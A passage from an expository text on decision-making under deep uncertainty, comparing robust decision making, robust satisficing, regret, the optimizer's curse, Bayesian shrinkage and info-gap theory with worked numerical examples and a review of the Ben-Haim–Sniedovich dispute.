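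Caution about the worst states of the world has much less effect. The longer-lasting projects still rank higher, and the conservative one still ranks well even for donors who also dislike unknown probabilities. Cage-free campaigns do well under nearly every attitude, partly because Rethink Priorities considered hens very likely to be sentient and thought the campaigns had a good record.

The figures are much less certain than the pattern. Many of the inputs were guesses, including how long the effects of preventing a catastrophe last and how much a hen or a shrimp can suffer. Rethink Priorities considered only small donations at one point in time, so the results don't show how a donor should divide a large budget.

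Attitudes to risk also affected choices within a single cause. A campaign for road safety laws, with about a 24% chance of success, had roughly the same expected value as the malaria charity. Low to moderate aversion to the risk of making no difference cut the campaign's value relative to the charity's by at least half. But a donor who funded ten such campaigns with independent chances of success would have a 94% chance that at least one succeeded.

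## Good-enough performance across futures without agreed probabilities

Many of the inputs to that comparison of charities were guesses, but each was given a number. Planners who deal with climate change or water supply often cannot agree on such numbers. Lempert (2025) argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that relying on predictions in these cases can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. Robust decision making (RDM), which he helped develop at RAND, instead uses computer models to find the conditions under which a plan would fail.

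### How Robust Decision Making works

RDM builds on two older planning methods. In scenario planning, people write a few detailed stories about the future and prepare for each. One well-known guide recommends only two or three stories, because people can't keep track of more. In assumption-based planning, they look for the assumptions that would ruin their plan if they turned out to be false. Around 2000, researchers at RAND began using computers to do both on a much larger scale. A typical study has six steps:

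1. Analysts build a model of the system, such as a river basin that supplies a city.
2. Together with the people who have to decide, they list candidate plans and choose what to measure.
3. They set a plausible range for each uncertain input and pick many combinations of inputs. Each combination is one future.
4. They run the model to score every plan in every future.
5. They look for the conditions under which a plan does badly.
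6. They revise the plans, add new ones and repeat the process.

The fifth step, called scenario discovery, usually teaches planners the most. If a water plan fails in 300 of 1,000 futures, and nearly all of the 300 combine a long drought with fast population growth, that pattern is more useful than the number of failures because the agency can watch for those two conditions or change the plan to cope with them. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes a proposal to run extra simulations near the border between success and failure, so that analysts can be more confident about where it lies.

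RDM leaves decision-makers with a small number of trade-offs to think about, and its developers often stress that it does not pick the best plan. But they have also recommended robust satisficing as a suitable standard for choosing under deep uncertainty, and Mogensen and Thorstad examine that recommendation.

### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

*Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000), an early application, examines whether governments should subsidize low-emission energy as well as tax carbon. Economic theory favors the tax alone unless markets fail in some further way. One such failure occurs when the first buyers of a new technology make it cheaper and better understood for everyone else but aren't paid for doing so.

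Their model contains many producers who differ in what they want from an energy source and in how much they dislike risk. Each chooses among a high-emission technology such as coal, a medium-emission one such as natural gas, and a low-emission one such as renewables or new nuclear power. Producers learn how well a technology works by asking others who have used it, and its cost may fall as more producers adopt it. Their choices determine emissions, which cause climate damage that slows economic growth.

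The model has more than 40 inputs, and many combinations of them are implausible. Robalino and Lempert kept only combinations that matched the energy market and emissions of 1995. They also required that a new technology take at least 20 years to grow from 1% to 50% of the market, since none had done so faster. Their search found 1,611 plausible combinations, in which annual emissions in the 21st century ranged from about 1 billion tons to more than 30 billion.

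The study compared three plans, each of which adjusts to events. The carbon tax starts at $100 per ton and rises by 5% a year, but drops back to $100 if the economy stops growing. The subsidy pays 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ends when that technology has more than half the market, or after 15 years if its share has not reached 20%. The third plan combines the tax and the subsidy.

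To score the plans, Robalino and Lempert used regret, which is the gap between a plan's result and the best result that any candidate plan achieves in the same future. If $v(a,f)$ is the result of plan $a$ in future $f$, then

$$\text{regret}(a,f)=\max_b v(b,f)-v(a,f)$$

Here the result is the present value of world economic output from 1995 to 2045. If the best plan for some future yields $95 trillion and another yields $93 trillion, the second plan's regret in that future is $2 trillion. Some analysts divide regret by the best achievable result to express it as a percentage.

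Varying every input at once would have taken too long and produced results nobody could interpret. Robalino and Lempert therefore used statistics to find four inputs that strongly affect the spread of low-emission technology: how fast costs fall with use, how much producers learn from one another, how much they dislike risk and how widely their preferences differ. They varied these four and the severity of climate damage, and held the other inputs at their averages.

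The tax alone did best when producers were nearly identical, learned little from one another and could expect little fall in costs. The combined plan did better when these effects were more than negligible, and the subsidy alone was never a good plan. Varied preferences help the combined plan because some producers are then eager to try something new. The subsidy turns them into early users, and others learn from their experience. In one set of cases, the combined plan did better when producers disliked risk very little or very much, and the tax alone did better in between. Producers who hardly mind risk adopt the new technology quickly and cheaply with a subsidy, while very cautious ones may not start at all without it.

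Robalino and Lempert then worked out how probable a policymaker would have to think it was that learning and falling costs mattered before preferring the combined plan. They did not estimate that probability themselves. The threshold was roughly one in three (odds of about 1:2), though it also depends on the chance of serious climate damage. So someone who puts the probability at 40% and someone who puts it at 90% can both support the combined plan without settling their disagreement.

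Finally, they searched about 5,000 points across the full range of inputs for exceptions. The tax alone did better when there was no learning, when there was little learning and producers had identical preferences, or when energy costs had no effect on growth. At some other points, the results varied too much by chance to tell which plan was better.

This search can find errors in conclusions drawn from the model, but not in the model itself. Robalino and Lempert admit that their account of how producers learn almost certainly matches real business networks poorly. Using several models helps somewhat, though it does not remove mistakes the models share. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies a robust method to several climate-economy models without assigning each a probability, and finds that allowing for their differences favors faster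 cuts.

### Robust satisficing and its rivals

To state the norm exactly, let $F$ be the set of futures and $t$ the threshold for an acceptable result. Robust satisficing selects the plan $a$ with the largest value of

$$\mu\big(\{f\in F: v(a,f)\ge t\}\big)$$

where $\mu$ measures how much of the set the plan covers. With a finite list of futures, the simplest measure is a count. The second version of the norm replaces futures with probability assignments. If $R$ is the set of assignments that the evidence allows, the planner selects the plan with the largest value of

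$$\mu\big(\{p\in R: E_p[v(a)]\ge t\}\big)$$

where $E_p[v(a)]$ is the expected result of plan $a$ according to $p$. Lempert and colleagues also want a plan to do reasonably well by different standards of value, since one group may care most about economic output and another about emissions.

*Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) gives a coin example that can be used to compare the second version with other rules. The chance of heads, $p$, is known only to be between 28% and 70%. Four of the example's six options are enough here. The expected gain is $4p$ for the heads bet, $4(1-p)$ for the tails bet and $2+p$ for the mixed bet. The last three columns show the share of the range from 28% to 70% over which each option meets the condition.

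| Option | Gain if heads | Gain if tails | Lowest expected gain | Best option | Expected gain at least 2.3 | Expected gain at least 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bet | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 8% | 30% | 24% |
| Tails bet | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 29% | 35% | 29% |
| Mixed bet | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 63% | 95% | 71% |
| Sure gain | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Someone who follows Broome's advice to rely on a best guess, and who puts the chance of heads at 70%, takes the heads bet, with an expected gain of 2.8. If the true chance is 28%, the bet's expected gain is only 1.12, less than half the sure gain. The main argument for robust satisficing is that relying on a best guess can lead to a bet that does this badly when the guess is wrong, but not every best guess does. Someone whose best guess is 50% takes the mixed bet, whose expected gain never falls below 2.28.

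Maximin, applied to expected gains, selects the sure gain because it has the highest figure in the "lowest expected gain" column. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy modelling, describes maximin as often too conservative. It also covers minimax regret, which selects the plan with the smallest maximum regret, and concludes that no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique robust answer.

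The domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in 1966, counts the probability assignments under which each option is best. The mixed bet is best under 63% of them. Robust satisficing counts the assignments under which each option is good enough. Raising the threshold for "good enough" slightly, from 2.3 to 2.4, changes the choice from the sure gain to the mixed bet.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare the set $R$ to a committee in which each probability assignment is a member with an opinion, and object that many rules give too much power to one or two members. One permissive rule allows any option that is best on at least one assignment. In the coin example, it allows the heads bet even though only 8% of members prefer it. The opposite rule allows only options that are best on every assignment, and in this example no option qualifies. Maximin judges each option only by the opinion of the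 member most pessimistic about it. Mogensen and Thorstad also point out that a rule that considers only the extremes would rank two tax policies equally if they did equally well in the most favorable economy and equally badly in the least favorable, even if one did much better in between.

### Whether counting futures assumes that they are equally likely

People who use RDM often see it as a way to do without probabilities. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026), for example, lists among RDM's strengths that it needs no input probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad's first challenge is that counting futures may amount to giving each the same probability.

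In 1972, the operational researcher Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues were interested in planning problems in which the first decision limits later ones. Gupta and Rosenhead (1968), in *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions*, had already noted that a long-range investment scheme that looks best today may turn out less than good over time. *Robustness and Optimality as Criteria for Decisions*, a comment on the 1972 work, describes robustness as a supplementary criterion for choosing the first of several decisions.

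Rosenhead's measure, robustness, is the share of acceptable long-run plans that remain possible after the first decision. Suppose a company is deciding where to build its first factory and there are 20 acceptable layouts for its eventual network. If building in the north leaves 15 of these possible and building in the south leaves 8, the northern site has a robustness of 0.75 and the southern site 0.40. Rosenhead and his colleagues noted that their criterion gives the same ranking as maximizing expected utility with a step utility and equal probabilities, which makes it a version of the probability-of-success rule.

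Equal probabilities depend on how the analyst describes the futures, so they are less neutral than they may look. Suppose a plan succeeds only if the price of batteries halves within ten years, and the evidence suggests that halving could take anywhere from 5 to 20 years. An analyst who samples the number of years evenly finds that the plan succeeds in a third of the futures, because 5 to 10 years is a third of the range. A colleague who describes the same range as 0.5 to 2 halvings per decade and samples that evenly finds that the plan succeeds in two thirds of them, even though both analysts use the same evidence.

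The version based on probability assignments has a similar problem. Calling a 63% share "most" of the range requires a way to measure the range, and the table gives equal weight to every chance of heads from 28% to 70%. Starr made the same assumption explicitly by imagining that someone draws a probability assignment at random. But Savage pointed out that a probability over probabilities reduces to a single probability. If every chance of heads in that range is equally likely to be right, the overall chance of heads is their average, 49%. The planner could then maximize expected value, and would take the mixed bet, which has an expected gain of 2.49.

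Mogensen and Thorstad suggest an answer for this version of the norm. A probability measure applies to a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Some philosophers, such as James Joyce, think that incomplete evidence does not support any single probability assignment, and that the right response is to hold the whole set of assignments. If so, no member of the set is the correct one, and $\mu$ cannot be the probability that a member is correct. It only measures how much of the set supports an option.

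They are not sure how convincing this is, and the answer has at least two weaknesses. People may find it natural to measure the committee's support only because they are imagining that one member is right. RDM researchers also often describe probabilities as unknown, which implies that correct ones exist. Even if the answer works, it doesn't settle which measure $\mu$ the planner should use, so the two battery analysts would still disagree.

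The answer also doesn't work for the version that RDM studies normally use, which counts futures. Exactly one future will happen, so a measure over futures looks just like a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the objection harder to avoid in this case, and they seem to be right.

A planner can sometimes compare plans without counting the futures in which each succeeds. If one plan succeeds in every future where another does, and in some further futures too, it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities are. This comparison rarely settles a difficult choice, because each plan usually succeeds in some future where the other fails. The planner can then report, as Robalino and Lempert did, how likely certain conditions would have to be for each plan to be the better choice. This shows people that the choice depends on probabilities and lets them apply their own.

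Even that approach needs some weights. In their probability map, Robalino and Lempert divided economies into six levels according to how closely they matched the standard economic picture. They varied the probability of the level at one end and split the rest equally among the other five. A different split could have changed the odds of 1:2. A defender of RDM could reply that the method was meant only to keep a large investment from depending on a very speculative estimate. That is a reasonable aim, but more modest than doing without probabilities.

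### Why settle for good enough

Mogensen and Thorstad's second challenge is that wanting robustness doesn't explain why a planner should accept results that are merely good enough. The domain criterion is also robust, since it considers the whole set of probability assignments, but it counts how often each plan is best.

RDM researchers sometimes cite Simon's work on satisficing in support. His house seller accepts the first good offer because searching and calculating take time and effort, and analysts who use 1,611 combinations instead of every possible one also save effort. But by the time planners apply the norm, they have already scored all the plans and can compare them, so saving effort is no longer a reason to ignore how good each plan is.

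Optimizing and satisficing can also be hard to tell apart. M. Benham, a British civil servant who wrote in the same publication as *Robustness and Optimality as Criteria for Decisions*, imagined a decision-maker who learns that finding the best solution would be expensive and accepts anything within 5% of it. Benham thought it hardly mattered whether one called this person an optimizer or a satisficer.

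Mogensen and Thorstad look for a better justification in the theory of voting. If we treat probability assignments as voters, the domain criterion works like an election in which each person votes for one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

Approval voting is less vulnerable to vote-splitting than an ordinary election. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combination of taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone, so the combination wins. Now suppose there are two versions of the combination, one with a slightly larger subsidy, and its supporters divide evenly between them. In an ordinary election, the tax alone wins by 40% to 30% and 30%, although most voters like it less than either combination. In an approval election, most supporters of one combination would presumably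 approve of the other too, so the tax would not win in this way.

The same thing can happen to the coin bets. If someone offers three almost identical versions of the mixed bet, each may be best on about 21% of the probability assignments. The tails bet, which is best on nearly 29%, then wins under the domain criterion. Robust satisficing with the line at 2.4 avoids this, because each version of the mixed bet still has an acceptable expected gain on about 71% of the assignments. This matters to planners because they can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

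This is a strong argument against the domain criterion, but a weaker one for satisficing. Voters could also score each option by its expected value, and the planner could add up the scores. This method avoids vote-splitting too, because splitting an option into similar versions does not change any other option's score. But if all voters have equal weight, adding up their scores is the same as maximizing expected value at the average probability of 49%. The vote-splitting argument therefore supports Broome's kind of advice just as well. Someone who prefers approval voting needs a further reason, such as stopping a few voters with enormous scores from deciding everything, which was also the worry about fanaticism.

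Supporters of approval voting also claim that it more often elects a candidate who would beat every other candidate in a two-way contest. It did not do so for the coin with the line at 2.3. The mixed bet has a higher expected gain than the sure gain on 83% of the probability assignments, and it also beats both other bets. Robust satisficing still selects the sure gain, because the mixed bet falls slightly below the line when the chance of heads is under 30%. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that other voting methods without a threshold may be better than both methods they compare, and they consider this the greatest difficulty for combining robustness with satisficing.

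A familiar objection to satisficing, and an easier one to answer, is that if several plans are equally robust, satisficing as stated permits any of them, even one that does worse than another in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition for a good choice and using other grounds to choose among the plans that pass, such as ruling out those that are worse in every future.

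### Defining good enough by regret

The defence against vote-splitting works only if adding a new plan cannot change whether an old one is acceptable. Robust decision making (RDM) studies usually break this condition because they define "good enough" as having little regret, and a plan's regret depends on the best available plan.

Suppose plan A has little regret in four of seven futures and plan B has little regret in the other three, so A is more robust. An analyst then adds plan C, which does far better than A in two of A's four futures and very badly everywhere else. A and C now each have little regret in two futures, while B still has little regret in three. B is therefore the most robust plan, even though the results of A and B have not changed. With a fixed performance threshold, adding C could not change the comparison between A and B.

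In 2003, Lempert and two colleagues defended regret because decision-makers want plans that will not look foolish in retrospect compared with the alternatives they had. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that people want this but give much more weight to avoiding arbitrary reversals. They also argue that a fixed threshold fits the idea of catastrophe better than regret does. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every plan would have zero regret, but the result would still be a catastrophe.

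In futures where every plan falls below a fixed line, regret still distinguishes the plans that limit the damage from those that don't. If one plan would leave 10 million people without water and another 50 million, both fail, but only the second has a large regret. A planner can use a fixed line to judge whether a result is acceptable and report regret separately for the futures in which every plan fails. This is less simple than a single count, but that may not matter much, given how much the count depends on the analyst's choices.

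### Whether RDM improves decisions

Lempert and three colleagues wrote in 2006 that researchers must ultimately test empirically whether RDM helps people make better decisions. Researchers have since studied how people use and perceive the method. Groves, Knopman and colleagues (2008), in *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers*, summarize workshops with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in southern California. The agency's managers were used to uncertain weather and population forecasts but now also had to consider lasting climate change. RDM researchers have also used surveys and laboratory experiments to compare ways of presenting uncertain information.

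Studies like these can show whether managers understand the method and consider it useful, but not whether a plan made with it leads to better results decades later. Nobody can observe those results yet for policies whose effects last for centuries. Even for a reservoir with a 30-year life, researchers would need to compare many agencies, because a bad plan can succeed by luck and nobody can observe what the same agency would have done with a different method.

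There is evidence that traditional forecasting often fails under deep uncertainty, but this evidence supports any other alternative as much as it supports RDM. One could also argue that RDM is the kind of method that should work, given what psychologists know about how people decide. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that we know very little about which kinds of method produce good results over very long periods, and that if we knew more, we would not be so deeply uncertain. They remain open to indirect evidence.

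Such evidence might come from simulations, in which researchers know the true conditions and can check how well each rule performs, although the result depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real world. It might also come from shorter-term decisions about water or energy. If agencies that used RDM had fewer shortages at similar cost, that would be evidence for it, though success over 20 years is limited evidence about a policy meant to last 200.

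## Errors in estimates and the probability of success

People turn to robust satisficing because they fear their best guess may be wrong. But errors cause trouble even when every option has a sound estimate, because the option with the highest estimate is often the one analysts have overestimated most. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. The usual remedy is to correct the estimates, while info-gap theory replaces expected value with a threshold rule.

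### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler define an option's true value as the expected value that analysts would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. In practice, analysts can only estimate it. Suppose three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and expects its estimated value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment rises to 1.54 with ten options and, according to Muehlhauser (2011) in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, to about 2 with thirty.

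Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that if each estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is not underestimated on average. Its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. The truly best option's error averages zero because its estimate is not used to identify it. The chosen option's error must therefore average zero or more.

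The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment falls to 0.54, and the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time. With true values of −2, 0 and 2, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The 2006 paper gave average disappointments of 0.22 and 0.05 for these two cases, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them after a reader pointed out an error.

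The highest estimate tends to overstate its option's value, but shared errors weaken this effect. Suppose two equally good options each have an estimate that is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate overstates the value by 5 points on average. If both errors come from the same mistaken assumption and always match, the average overstatement is zero.

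The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing the option with the highest estimate isn't necessarily a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, that option is still the best choice, and the mistake is to take its estimate at face value. That mistake can do harm later, for example if a foundation sets its budget by adding up the estimates for all the programmes it selected.

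When some estimates are noisier than others, the curse can change which option is best. One of Muehlhauser's readers imagined ten boxes of gold coins. The first is accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine include a random error of up to 19 coins in either direction, and range from 36 to 60. Each of the nine contains 45 coins, so a person who takes the box labelled 60 gets 5 fewer coins than they would have from the first.

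### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes what the chooser would expect of such options before seeing the analysis. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed and the errors are independent, the corrected value is

$$\hat v=m+k(V-m),\qquad k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

where $V$ is the estimate, $m$ is the average true value of comparable options, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of those true values, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The larger the error, the closer the corrected value is to $m$.

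Suppose a foundation estimates that a new programme will score 70, with an error of 20, and that an established one will score 60, with an error of 5. The true scores of comparable programmes average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. For the new programme, $k$ is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2, so the corrected value is 54. For the established one, $k$ is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, so the corrected value is 58 and it now ranks first.

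An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the foundation knows only the estimate and needs to infer the true value. If the prior is correct, the corrected figure is the average true value of programmes with that estimate, and choosing the highest corrected figure does not lead to disappointment on average.

The result depends on the prior. If the true scores of comparable programmes have a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10, the corrected values are about 64 and 60, and the new programme is better. The ranking changes at a standard deviation of about 19. A foundation with many similar programmes can estimate this standard deviation from the estimates themselves, which is the idea behind the hierarchical models used by Gelman and by Smith and Winkler. If 30 new programmes have estimates with a standard deviation of 22.4 and errors of 20, the true scores have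 a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{22.4^2-20^2}\approx 10$. But if the errors are really 15, the true scores have a standard deviation of about 17, and $k$ rises from 0.2 to 0.55. Anyone who applies the remedy therefore needs a good idea of how large the errors are and how much of the error is common to different estimates.

Muehlhauser applies the argument to a charity evaluator who is sceptical of an analysis in which reducing existential risk from AI has astronomical expected value. The formula can strongly support such scepticism. Suppose $m$ is 0, $\tau$ is 10 and the error is always as large as the estimate. An estimate of 10 then shrinks to 5, and an estimate of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.1, so the larger claim ends up with the lower value. But this result depends on a normal prior, under which a true value of 1,000 is practically impossible. The formula can't be used to determine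 whether a few projects really are thousands of times better than the rest, and a person who thinks they are should use a different prior, which may shrink the large estimate much less.

### Info-gap robustness

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Yakov Ben-Haim (2024), an engineer at the Technion in Israel, accepts that the Bayesian remedy removes the curse but objects to the probability distributions it needs: "where do you get these pdf's?" He developed info-gap theory for people who have an estimate but don't know how wrong it could be. This form of robust satisficing selects the option that can withstand the largest error and still meet the threshold.

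Formally, let $Q(h)$ be the set of true values that are possible if errors are no larger than $h$. As $h$ grows, the set can only expand. An option's robustness is the largest $h$ for which every value in the set meets the threshold. If the foundation measures each error in multiples of its scale $s$, an option with estimate $V$ could have a true value as low as $V-hs$. Setting this equal to the threshold $c$ gives

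$$\hat h=\frac{V-c}{s}$$

or zero if the estimate is below the threshold. With the threshold at 50, the new programme's robustness is (70 − 50)/20 = 1, and the established programme's is (60 − 50)/5 = 2. The foundation should therefore choose the established programme. If each true score is normally distributed around its estimate with a standard deviation equal to the error scale, the chances of reaching 50 are 84% for the new programme and 98% for the established one.

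| Threshold | Robustness of new programme | Its chance of success | Robustness of established programme | Its chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 84% | 2.00 | 98% |
| 55 | 0.75 | 77% | 1.00 | 84% |
| 58 | 0.60 | 73% | 0.40 | 66% |
| 65 | 0.25 | 60% | 0 | 16% |
| 75 | 0 | 40% | 0 | 0.1% |

The ranking reverses at a threshold of about 56.7, where (70 − c)/20 equals (60 − c)/5. Someone who needs more than that should choose the new programme despite its larger error. The probability-of-success rule favours long shots when the threshold is above both estimates. Neither programme has any robustness there, so the theory gives no basis for choosing between them, even though their chances of success are very different.

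An option has zero robustness at a threshold equal to its own estimate, since any unfavourable error leads to failure. Ben-Haim uses this to argue against optimizing, because a person who maximizes the estimate can't rely on getting it. The same is true of every option, so someone who chooses the established programme can't rely on getting 60 either. The option with the highest estimate may also be the most robust at a lower threshold, as the new programme is at 58.

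### When the more robust option is more likely to succeed

In the table, the programme with the higher robustness always has the better chance of success. Ben-Haim, in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, calls this the proxy property. Where it holds, people can maximize the probability of success without knowing what that probability is. His general theorem compares two options whose losses depend on an uncertain quantity $q$, and both succeed if the loss stays at or below a critical level. It has five conditions:

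1. The uncertainty reduces to the single number $q$, and neither option's loss ever falls as $q$ rises. (If both losses fall as $q$ rises, one can reverse the sign of $q$.)
2. The set of possible values of $q$ never loses a member as $h$ grows.
3. The largest value in each option's set changes continuously with $h$ at the point where $h$ equals that option's robustness.
4. Both options have positive, finite robustness.
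5. The sets are "coherent" with the true probability distribution.

To define coherence, let $b_i$ be the largest value of $q$ that option $i$ can withstand, and let $w_i(h)$ be the largest value in its set. The sets and the distribution are coherent if, for one of the two options, which we can call $i$,

$$P_i(q\le b_i)>P_j(q\le b_j)\quad\text{and}\quad b_i-w_i(h)>b_j-w_j(h)$$

where $j$ is the other option and the second inequality holds at both options' levels of robustness. If the first four conditions hold, the proxy property holds if and only if the fifth does.

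This theorem is less informative than it looks, because the first inequality just means that option $i$ is more likely to succeed and, given the other conditions, the second is equivalent to $i$ being more robust. Checking for coherence directly therefore requires already knowing which option is more likely to succeed. Ben-Haim's two special cases are more useful because people can sometimes check them without knowing this.

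In the first, neither the sets nor the probability distribution depends on the option chosen. Suppose a town can build a sea wall 4 or 5 metres high, and its choice has no effect on the sea. The higher wall holds back every flood the lower one does, so the town can rank the walls without probabilities, as planners who use RDM sometimes can, and without estimating the flood's height.

In such cases, maximizing robustness can lead to excess if nothing else limits the choice. Ben-Haim mentions travellers deciding how long to allow for the journey to the airport, when arriving early is inconvenient but arriving late is terrible. Allowing more time always makes them more robust against delays, so a traveller who cared only about robustness would have no reason to prefer three hours to ten. They need a second objective, such as not wasting the day.

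The second special case allows the uncertainty to differ between options, as it does for the two programmes. For each option, $q$ must be rescaled by a continuous, strictly increasing function so that the rescaled $q$ has the same probability distribution for every option. The set for a given $h$ must contain exactly the values whose rescaled size is at most $h$. The foundation can rescale by subtracting the estimate from the true score and dividing by the error scale. This works if each estimate is the mean of the possible true scores, the error scales are in the right proportion and the two distributions have the same shape.

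The foundation doesn't need to know that shape, or how large the errors are overall. If the standard deviations are really 40 and 10 instead of 20 and 5, the chances of reaching 50 fall to 69% for the new programme and 84% for the established one, so the established programme is still ahead. But if only the established programme's error is larger than the foundation thinks, and is really 20, the foundation has chosen the wrong programme, because the established one has a 69% chance of success and the new one has 84%.

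The proxy property can also fail when the two distributions differ in shape. Suppose the established programme has a 10% chance of scoring 45 and otherwise scores about 61.7, while the new one has an 80% chance of scoring 60 and otherwise scores 110. The means and standard deviations are the same as before, so the calculated robustness is still 2 for the established programme and 1 for the new one. But the new programme is now certain to reach 50, while the established one has a 10% chance of failing. An option with a small chance of a very bad outcome can look very robust to an analyst who knows only its standard deviation.

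Ben-Haim himself gives a counterexample, which we can illustrate with a factory choosing how many inspectors to hire. With $r$ inspectors, the probability that the loss is no larger than $x$ is $1-e^{-rx}$, so extra inspectors make large losses less likely. The analyst mistakenly uses sets of losses from 0 to $rh$, which widen with each extra inspector. If the factory can survive a loss of up to 1, its robustness is $1/r$. Hiring two inspectors instead of one lowers robustness from 1 to 0.5 but raises the chance of survival from 63% to 86%, so maximizing robustness means choosing the less safe option.

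Ben-Haim argues that decision makers can find suitable sets by trial and error, without knowing the probabilities. Foraging animals and competing firms that happen to use suitable sets survive more often, even if they know nothing about the theorem. This could explain why simple rules work well in familiar settings, where the same kind of choice recurs. But trial and error offers little reassurance about a decision nobody has faced before, and none about one where a single failure would prevent further learning.

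### The dispute over info-gap theory

The operational researcher Moshe Sniedovich began a campaign in Australia against info-gap theory at the end of 2006, and calls it a "voodoo decision theory". In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, he objects that its supporters recommend it for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be no better than a rumour, but still measure robustness outwards from that estimate. He argues that a model can't turn a wild guess into a reliable decision unless someone can show how.

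Suppose an unknown quantity could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the estimate is 50. Plan A works only if the true value is between 45 and 55. Plan B works everywhere except between 52 and 53. Plan A can withstand an error of 5 and plan B an error of only 2, so info-gap theory favours A. But A works in 10% of the range and B in 99%. If the estimate is little more than a guess, B looks much better. RDM would probably reveal this, since it samples futures from the whole range.

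Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the analysis isn't local, because the sets around the estimate keep expanding, usually without limit. He adds that the theory doesn't assume the estimate is right, but measures how wrong it could be before the plan fails. This is a fair description of the method, but it doesn't answer the objection. The calculation for plan B stops at 52, the first point where the plan fails, so the plan's robustness doesn't depend on what happens further out, however far the sets expand.

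Locality does no harm when a plan that fails at one level of error also fails at every worse level. The sea wall fits this pattern because any flood higher than one that overtops it will overtop it too. The first condition of the proxy theorem guarantees this pattern, and plan B violates that condition. Sniedovich's objection is therefore strongest for complicated systems in which failures could occur anywhere.

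He also argues that info-gap robustness is a simple instance of maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. One way to see this is through a game in which you choose an option and claim an error margin $h$, and an opponent then picks the worst true value within that margin. You score $h$ if the option still meets the threshold and 0 otherwise. The highest score you can guarantee with an option is its robustness, so choosing the most robust option is maximin applied to this game.

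Ben-Haim answers that the two rules can lead to different choices. In the foundation's case, if errors can be as large as their scales, the new programme could score as little as 50 and the established one as little as 55, so the foundation would choose the established programme under maximin. But if the foundation needs 58, the new programme is more robust, at 0.6 against 0.4. Neither programme can guarantee 58 if errors can be as large as their scales, and Ben-Haim thinks the foundation should then choose the one that succeeds over a wider range of errors. He concedes that an observer can always describe the choice as maximin by assuming a different error limit. With a limit of half the error scales, for example, the worst score is 60 for the new programme and 57.5 for the established one, so the new programme is also the maximin choice.

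Ben-Haim and Sniedovich are both right, because they apply maximin to different things. Ben-Haim applies it to the programme's score, with a fixed limit on the error, while Sniedovich applies it to the error margin itself. Ben-Haim's distinction still has some practical value, since some people know what result they need but can't say how large the errors might be. In *The satisficing vs optimizing debate*, Sniedovich adds that info-gap theory also optimizes, since it maximizes robustness, and that the important question is what to optimize and what to treat as a requirement.

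### Correcting the estimates or changing the rule

The optimizer's curse is a reason to correct estimates, but not by itself a reason to stop maximizing expected value. Once the foundation has shrunk its estimates to 54 and 58, the established programme has the higher expected value, so the foundation can choose it without using a threshold. Preferring well-tested options to speculative ones can therefore be consistent with maximizing expected value.

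Changing to a threshold rule doesn't remove the curse either. Suppose three programmes each have a 50% chance of success, and the foundation estimates these chances from ten independent trials of each. The highest of the three estimates will average about 63%. If the foundation requires a 60% chance of success, at least one programme will wrongly appear to qualify about 76% of the time.

Info-gap robustness has the same weakness if the foundation calculates it from uncorrected estimates. With a threshold of 58, the new programme is more robust and appears to have a 73% chance of success, compared with 66% for the established one. With the original prior, whose standard deviation is 10, the corrected chances are 33% for the new programme and 50% for the established one, so the foundation would choose the wrong programme. Dividing by the error scale accounts for how noisy an estimate is but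 doesn't correct the estimate itself.

Robustness may still be useful when the foundation can't agree on a full prior. If it sets the threshold at 50, the average score of comparable programmes, robustness favours the established programme. Expected value after shrinkage favours the same programme for any prior standard deviation below about 19, so in that range robustness gives the same answer with less information. Above it, the true scores vary so much that the new programme's high estimate is more likely to reflect real quality, and the foundation would lose expected value by relying on robustness.

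The case is stronger when value jumps at the threshold, as it does for the sea wall, and when larger errors can only make the outcome worse. The planner must also know roughly how the errors of different options compare, and at least one option must have an estimate well above the threshold.

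## Rules compared in models of a lake, the climate and the Colorado River

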